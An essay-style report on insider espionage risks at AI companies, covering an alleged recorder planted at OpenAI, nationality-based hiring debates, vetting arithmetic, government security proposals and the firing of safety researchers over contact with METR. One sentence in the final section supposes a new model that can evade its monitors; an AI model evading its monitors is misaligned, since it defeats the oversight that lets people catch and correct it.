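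Footage from the other cameras gave OpenAI a suspect, but it was weak evidence because employees walk past meeting rooms for many reasons. The camera OpenAI installed after the discovery produced better evidence, because it allegedly showed Alfozan going straight to the place where the recorder had been. OpenAI had kept quiet about the device for a few days. If it had immediately warned all its staff, whoever planted the recorder would probably have stayed away.

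AI also seems to have sped up the investigation. A model can compare a device's software with thousands of logged questions far faster than a person can. OpenAI has not explained exactly what its models did, and the complaint does not name the chatbot that received the prompts about building a recorder. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI had access to records that most employers would not have. Someone who used a competitor's chatbot, or a model running on a home computer, would leave no such records with the company.

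### Which defences were missing

A camera in the conference room could have shown who planted the recorder. Executives may dislike being filmed, and a hacker who took over the camera could read whiteboards and screens. A camera without a microphone, pointed only at the door, would mostly avoid these problems and still show who entered when the room was empty.

Only executives and their assistants could book the room, but this rule did not keep other people out. Alfozan allegedly walked in without permission on 5 October, five days after the company found the recorder. A lock that opened only for people on that day's guest list would have stopped him or forced him to find help, unless someone held the door for him.

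OpenAI could also limit what its internal tools reveal about executives. RAND has warned about this kind of exposure in company AI tools generally. Engineers need to find free rooms, but they rarely need to know where executives are meeting an outside partner. The tool could show such details only to people invited to the meeting, and alert security staff when anyone else keeps asking for them. Even if the tool withheld the details, the alert might reveal the person's interest before any recorder was in place.

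Other precautions cost very little. Staff can block unused USB ports, or fit the back of a television with a seal that breaks if someone reaches behind the set. They can scan for unfamiliar Wi-Fi devices, although a scan would miss a recorder that only saves to a memory card. People can leave phones and laptops outside the most sensitive meetings.

The $24 recorder was well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to its weakest grade of attacker. But an amateur without a job at OpenAI would have struggled to get near the television, which is one reason the case has led to calls for stricter hiring. Better locks and regular searches would also work against employees whose backgrounds raise no suspicion.

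## Who may work at AI companies, and what government should do

A few days before the charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan became public in October 2026, former AI researcher Jacob Coxon said on Patrick Bet-David's podcast that China already had spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic. He told Bet-David he was "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself.

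### What Coxon's claim rests on

Coxon offered little to support the number. He said employees talked about infiltration, sometimes as a joke, and that he took it seriously, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026). Jokes at work show that employees think about spies, but they are not evidence that there are any. Coxon accused nobody by name. When Bet-David mentioned Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, Coxon said he did not think Chen was a spy and did not want a witch hunt. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*.

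Someone could share Coxon's confidence and still think that almost everyone at the company was innocent. If each employee independently had a one in 2,000 chance of working for a foreign intelligence service, a company of 5,000 would have a 92 per cent chance of employing at least one spy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar guess in March 2025. According to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*, he assumed that foreign services were targeting his company and others, and that some had already obtained sensitive information.

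Coxon wanted much stricter checks on staff. He said the companies did no background checks on people building what might be a superweapon. That claim seems to be wrong, because Google and OpenAI had already tightened their screening of employees and applicants by June 2024, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*. The companies have not published what the checks cover, so the checks may still be much weaker than Coxon would like.

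He pointed to SpaceX as a company with tighter hiring rules, but admitted that he was no expert on security procedures. He also expected the United States to ban Chinese citizens from these jobs eventually, which he found sad because some of them were his friends.

### The case for stricter rules

Mint reported that several Trump administration officials consider Chinese employees at AI companies a national security weakness and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. FBI director Kash Patel called protecting AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC on 16 October that companies and the government both "need to be wary" of commercial and state espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). He did not propose a hiring rule in the reported remarks.

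Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that AI companies may be unable to handle espionage alone, because many are young and have little experience with sophisticated spying, and because their business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

In January 2026, eleven US senators called for a complete ban on Chinese citizens working at the government's national laboratories, though they were not writing about private companies. About 3,200 Chinese citizens received approval to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. The senators argued that only a ban would be reliable because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, Beijing intimidates people overseas, and the Energy Department cannot properly check so many applicants when China hides their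 ties to the Communist Party.

Intimidation is a serious objection to vetting, because an honest engineer can pass every check and still give in two years later when someone threatens her parents. But the danger depends on where her parents live, which her citizenship doesn't reliably show. An American citizen with family in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Canada.

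Some campaigners worry about foreign employees in general. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, said an outsider could learn a lot from what a company was working on and who its partners were, without stealing a whole model. This is true, but American employees know these things too.

### Eighteen days without foreign users

The government briefly tried something close to a nationality rule in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person, including one inside the United States, use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the order on 30 June after negotiations.

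The official view could change quickly. When asked during the dispute whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, President Trump said, "Well, not now. But a week ago, maybe" (Subramanian, 2026, *Anthropic not security threat*).

Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from using the most advanced models but dropped the idea after the industry objected, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. The June order applied to only two models, but the department could issue another.

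It relied on export law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, or a "deemed export". Chip designers and defence contractors have worked under this rule for decades. However, the rule does not count permanent residents as foreign. A hiring policy that followed export law would therefore have let in Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who became a permanent resident in 2020.

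### How much the companies rely on foreign researchers

Roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to figures from a Georgetown University research centre quoted in Just Security. Many of them have since become American citizens, so a rule based on citizenship would exclude fewer than 70 per cent.

The most widely quoted figure about China comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38 per cent of top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37 per cent were American. Three years earlier, the shares were 27 and 31 per cent. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* turned this into a claim that almost 40 per cent of employees at American AI laboratories were Chinese, which the figure does not show. MacroPolo looked at researchers who published at a leading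 conference and judged where they came from by where they took their first degree. Many of a company's salespeople, lawyers and ordinary programmers never publish at such conferences.

AI companies do not publish figures on their foreign staff. The US government approved H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers, for 219 people at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, according to immigration records cited in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). The count leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, so it is a minimum.

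Losing these researchers would leave the companies with fewer people to do the work, and some of those who left would take jobs in China, where the government recruits heavily. In a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) argues that excluding people by nationality would shrink American research and speed up China's efforts to do without the United States. Simon would keep education and basic research open and add safeguards in clearly defined sensitive areas. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that pushing out Chinese researchers could waste America's lead.

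A sudden ban might also cause leaks, because Chinese competitors might be the employers most eager to hire researchers who lost their jobs in San Francisco. This argument is weaker for new applicants, who have not yet learned any secrets.

### Discrimination law

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, meaning the country a person or their family comes from. A separate immigration law forbids most discrimination by citizenship against Americans, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. It does not protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, but a company that rejected only Chinese visa holders could still face a claim of discrimination by national origin.

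Both laws make exceptions for some national security requirements. A company may hire only citizens for a job if a law, regulation or government contract requires it. An AI company therefore has much less freedom to impose a ban on its own than under a government order.

Employers can misjudge export rules, which do not require them to exclude refugees or people granted asylum. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, the company Coxon mentioned, alleging that it refused to hire people in both groups because of those rules. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

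California also makes background checks harder to keep secret. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character and way of life, state law gives that person the right to know about the investigation and request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it describes. But disclosure also helps correct mistakes, since the person investigated may be the only one who can tell that the report confuses them with someone of the same name.

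### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue spying and trade-secret theft on China's behalf, and ended it in February 2022.

*The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) provides the best public count, at 77 cases. Almost 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then, and some of the others were awaiting trial or living abroad, beyond prosecutors' reach. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused university researchers of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding.

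Several of these disclosure cases collapsed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, stood trial for allegedly hiding from NASA his ties to a Chinese university. An FBI agent admitted in court to giving Hu's employer false information about him. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after learning that the government had not required him to disclose the ties in question. In July 2021 they also dropped visa fraud charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military links, including one at Stanford and one at the University of California, San Francisco.

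The campaign also had successes. Prosecutors convicted Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer who tried to get jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. They also convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his links to a Chinese talent programme and of tax offences, though they never accused him of spying.

Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, said he had found no evidence that prosecutors chose cases out of racial bias. But he thought grouping cases under China's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to the country.

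*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the campaign's effect on other scientists by surveying 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 per cent had considered leaving the country, and 45 per cent of those who had received federal grants said they now avoided applying for them. It also found a steady rise in the number of scientists of Chinese descent moving from the United States to China.

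The survey cannot show how much of this the initiative caused. Anti-Asian hostility also rose during the pandemic, and Chinese universities were offering better jobs. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the fear extended far beyond the people prosecutors charged. An AI company that investigated only its Chinese employees would risk the same reaction, and those employees could easily find another job nearby.

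### Why most flagged employees would be innocent

Spies are hard to screen for because they are rare. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and uses a screen that catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. That would be remarkably accurate for a test of loyalty.

On average, the screen would catch 4.5 of the five spies and flag about 250 of the 4,995 innocent employees. Only about one in 56 of the people flagged would be a spy. A company that dismissed everyone flagged would lose 5 per cent of its honest staff and might still have a spy.

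Screening by nationality would be even cruder. Suppose that 1,000 of the employees are Chinese citizens, and that four of the five spies are among them. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove four spies and 996 innocent people. The fifth spy would keep his job, and an intelligence service that knew about the rule would recruit more people who aren't Chinese citizens. Ahmad Abouammo, who was convicted of acting as a Saudi agent at Twitter, was an American citizen.

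Supporters of vetting can reply that no sensible company would dismiss people because of one flag. A company could instead investigate all 254 more closely. If this second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 16 people would remain, including four spies. At 20 hours per case, the second round would take one investigator about two and a half years, a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

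But the two checks would rarely be independent. If the first flags an engineer because she often visits her parents in Beijing, the second may well flag her for the same reason. Each extra check also lets more spies through, and after two rounds the company would miss one of the five on average.

An AI company could reduce false alarms by concentrating its screening on the people who can do the most damage. If 200 employees could copy the model weights and one of them was a spy, the first screen would flag about 11 people. While it investigated, the company could leave all 11 in their jobs and rely on two-person control and limits on outbound data to make theft harder.

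Screening before hiring also misses people who change later. Mint reported that Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, told the Wall Street Journal that companies tend to verify someone's identity and then trust whatever they do. His firm sells software to detect insider risks, so he benefits if companies agree, but the Google case supports his point. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019, first spoke to a recruiter in China more than a year later, and received a job offer about three years after joining. Screening when he was hired could not have found either.

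### Vetting people by their access

Just Security proposes a system that would let AI companies keep hiring foreign researchers. Each company would write down who may use each kind of controlled technology and check people more thoroughly as their access increases. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who work with unreleased models, or test whether a model can help make weapons, would also answer questions about foreign travel, business interests and contacts. The few who could copy weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face continuous checks, including on their finances. The draft SL5 Standard also varies its checks by access.

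American arms-export rules already contain a version of this idea. In some circumstances, they let a foreign company share controlled information with employees of other nationalities if it checks them for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, rather than judging them by nationality alone.

The proposal would not help everyone. American licence exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover Chinese citizens, so a company may need a separate licence for each Chinese employee in a controlled role, and must keep them away from the work until the licence is granted. The government's policy is to refuse such licences for military technology. An AI company might therefore have to keep Chinese researchers out of some weapons tests even if it was certain of their loyalty.

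### What government could provide

Private companies cannot do some checks themselves, such as searching intelligence files to find out whether an applicant's former professor works for China's Ministry of State Security. The table compares the main proposals for government help. The costs of vetting and testing are rough estimates.

| Proposal | What the government had done by late 2026 | Likely cost |
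|---|---|---|
| Clearances and vetting | Cleared Anthropic for classified projects; ordered agencies to seek partnerships that may include vetting help | About $6,000 for each top-level investigation, and months of waiting |
| Intelligence briefings | FBI offices briefed companies; the same order allows wider sharing | Mostly officials' time |
| Federal tests of defences | The order allows joint exercises but requires none | Perhaps $6 million a year for a team of 20 |
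| Guarded sites | The order asked for a plan for high-security computing facilities | Tens of billions of dollars for full-size data centres |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. Companies can refuse to take part. The partnerships "may include" vetting, threat intelligence and joint tests, but the memorandum does not require all three.

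Clearances would cost little compared with researchers' salaries, but they take time. The Defense Department took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That clearance covers the company, and employees still need their own. The government normally gives full clearances only to American citizens, so requiring one for every sensitive research job would in effect limit those jobs to citizens. To avoid this, officials could vet foreign employees without giving them clearances, then recommend to the company what access they should have.

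Under that arrangement, the government would keep the intelligence files. But an employee might lose her access because of a secret accusation she had no chance to answer, and the example of the 254 flags suggests many such accusations would be false. An independent official who could read the file and hear her side would make the process fairer.

Briefings are the easiest proposal to carry out. Nevo recommends faster security clearances for key people in the industry, so that officials can tell them about specific threats. A warning that a particular consulting company is a front for Chinese intelligence would be far more useful to a security team than general advice about strangers on LinkedIn. But intelligence agencies may hold back the details to protect their sources.

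Nevo also wants government hackers to test the most important AI systems every three months by attacking them with secret software flaws, physical break-ins and tricks on employees. Some tests would start with a real employee's login, to see how far an insider could get. Private security firms already test AI companies, but they do not have an intelligence service's collection of secret flaws. Each test could use up some of that collection, because a flaw loses its value to the government once a company finds and fixes it.

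All this help depends on trust, which the government has damaged. In early 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stopped federal agencies from using its products, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. A separate appeals case over the designation was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

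In October, Anthropic warned investors that the government might respond to its political positions with "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Rahman reported. Foreign employees who share that fear may be reluctant to give officials a list of their relatives and foreign contacts. They might be more willing if the law barred immigration officials from using that information.

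### Moving research to guarded sites

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, proposed much more drastic changes in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted data centres with no outside connections, guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified information and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He expected the government to take a leading role by 2027 or 2028, when a few hundred of the most important researchers would move to a secure location. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argued for guarded sites away from the Bay Area.

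Moving out of San Francisco would remove some of the advantages the city gives a spy. A stranger could not easily turn up at the same playground every week, and the new site would not share cleaners or landlords with a competitor. Guards could also search everyone leaving the site.

History suggests that isolating a laboratory would not be enough. During the Second World War, the United States built its atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, on a remote plateau in New Mexico, with fences, guards and censored mail. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass still passed secrets to the Soviet Union by meeting its couriers on trips away from the site. Fuchs was a German-born British citizen whom Britain had cleared for secret work, while Hall and Greenglass were born in New York.

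Relocating researchers could also create leaks. If a company asked 300 researchers to move and 20 per cent refused, 60 people who know its best methods would be looking for jobs. California's ban on most non-compete agreements would let them join a competitor immediately. The government could offer high pay or appeal to patriotism, as it did in the 1940s, but the country was then at war and rival companies were not bidding for the researchers.

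Nevo suggests a more gradual approach. The government would study whether an extremely secure data centre is practical, then build small centres that can run finished models but not train large new ones. It could use these to test the security measures and, in an emergency, to house a model that proved unexpectedly dangerous. The government would own the full-size centres that came later and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories.

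This approach would protect model weights long before ideas, because most researchers could stay in San Francisco at first. It would also avoid committing tens of billions of dollars to buildings that may not suit the next generation of AI chips. The June memorandum comes closest to this approach. It gave officials 90 days to plan high-security computing facilities, but it did not order any company to use them or move its researchers.

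### When secrecy silences a warning

Stricter controls on information can also stop employees from warning people about danger. A document showing that a new model can evade its monitors would interest a competitor, but an outside safety expert would also need to see it.

On 9 October 2026, the day FBI agents arrested Alfozan, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

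The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

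Both accounts could be partly right. The researchers may have shared something they were not allowed to share, and their colleagues may still have concluded that talking to METR at all was dangerous. The messages to METR, the exact policy, and evidence of how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same thing would help settle the dispute. If OpenAI had tolerated similar messages when the results were flattering, its explanation would be hard to believe.

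Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 raised the same problem. OpenAI said it fired him for sharing a document with outside researchers, but he believed his complaints about weak security against spies had contributed to the decision. A company that punishes such warnings may make itself easier to steal from.

The law protects some disclosures, but it might not cover conversations like Korbak's. Federal law lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. METR is neither, and a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most severe safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not clearly protect a report to an outside tester.

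The stricter levels of RAND's plan for protecting research ideas would also make whistleblowing harder. If a company records every document a researcher opens and every message she sends, managers can quickly work out who contacted a regulator.

A company could reduce the conflict by agreeing in advance with METR or another tester on what its researchers may share and over which secure channel. Someone outside management could rule on unclear cases within a day or two. Researchers would then know whether they were allowed to send a document before they risked their jobs, and the security team would have a clear rule for telling an authorised warning from a leak.
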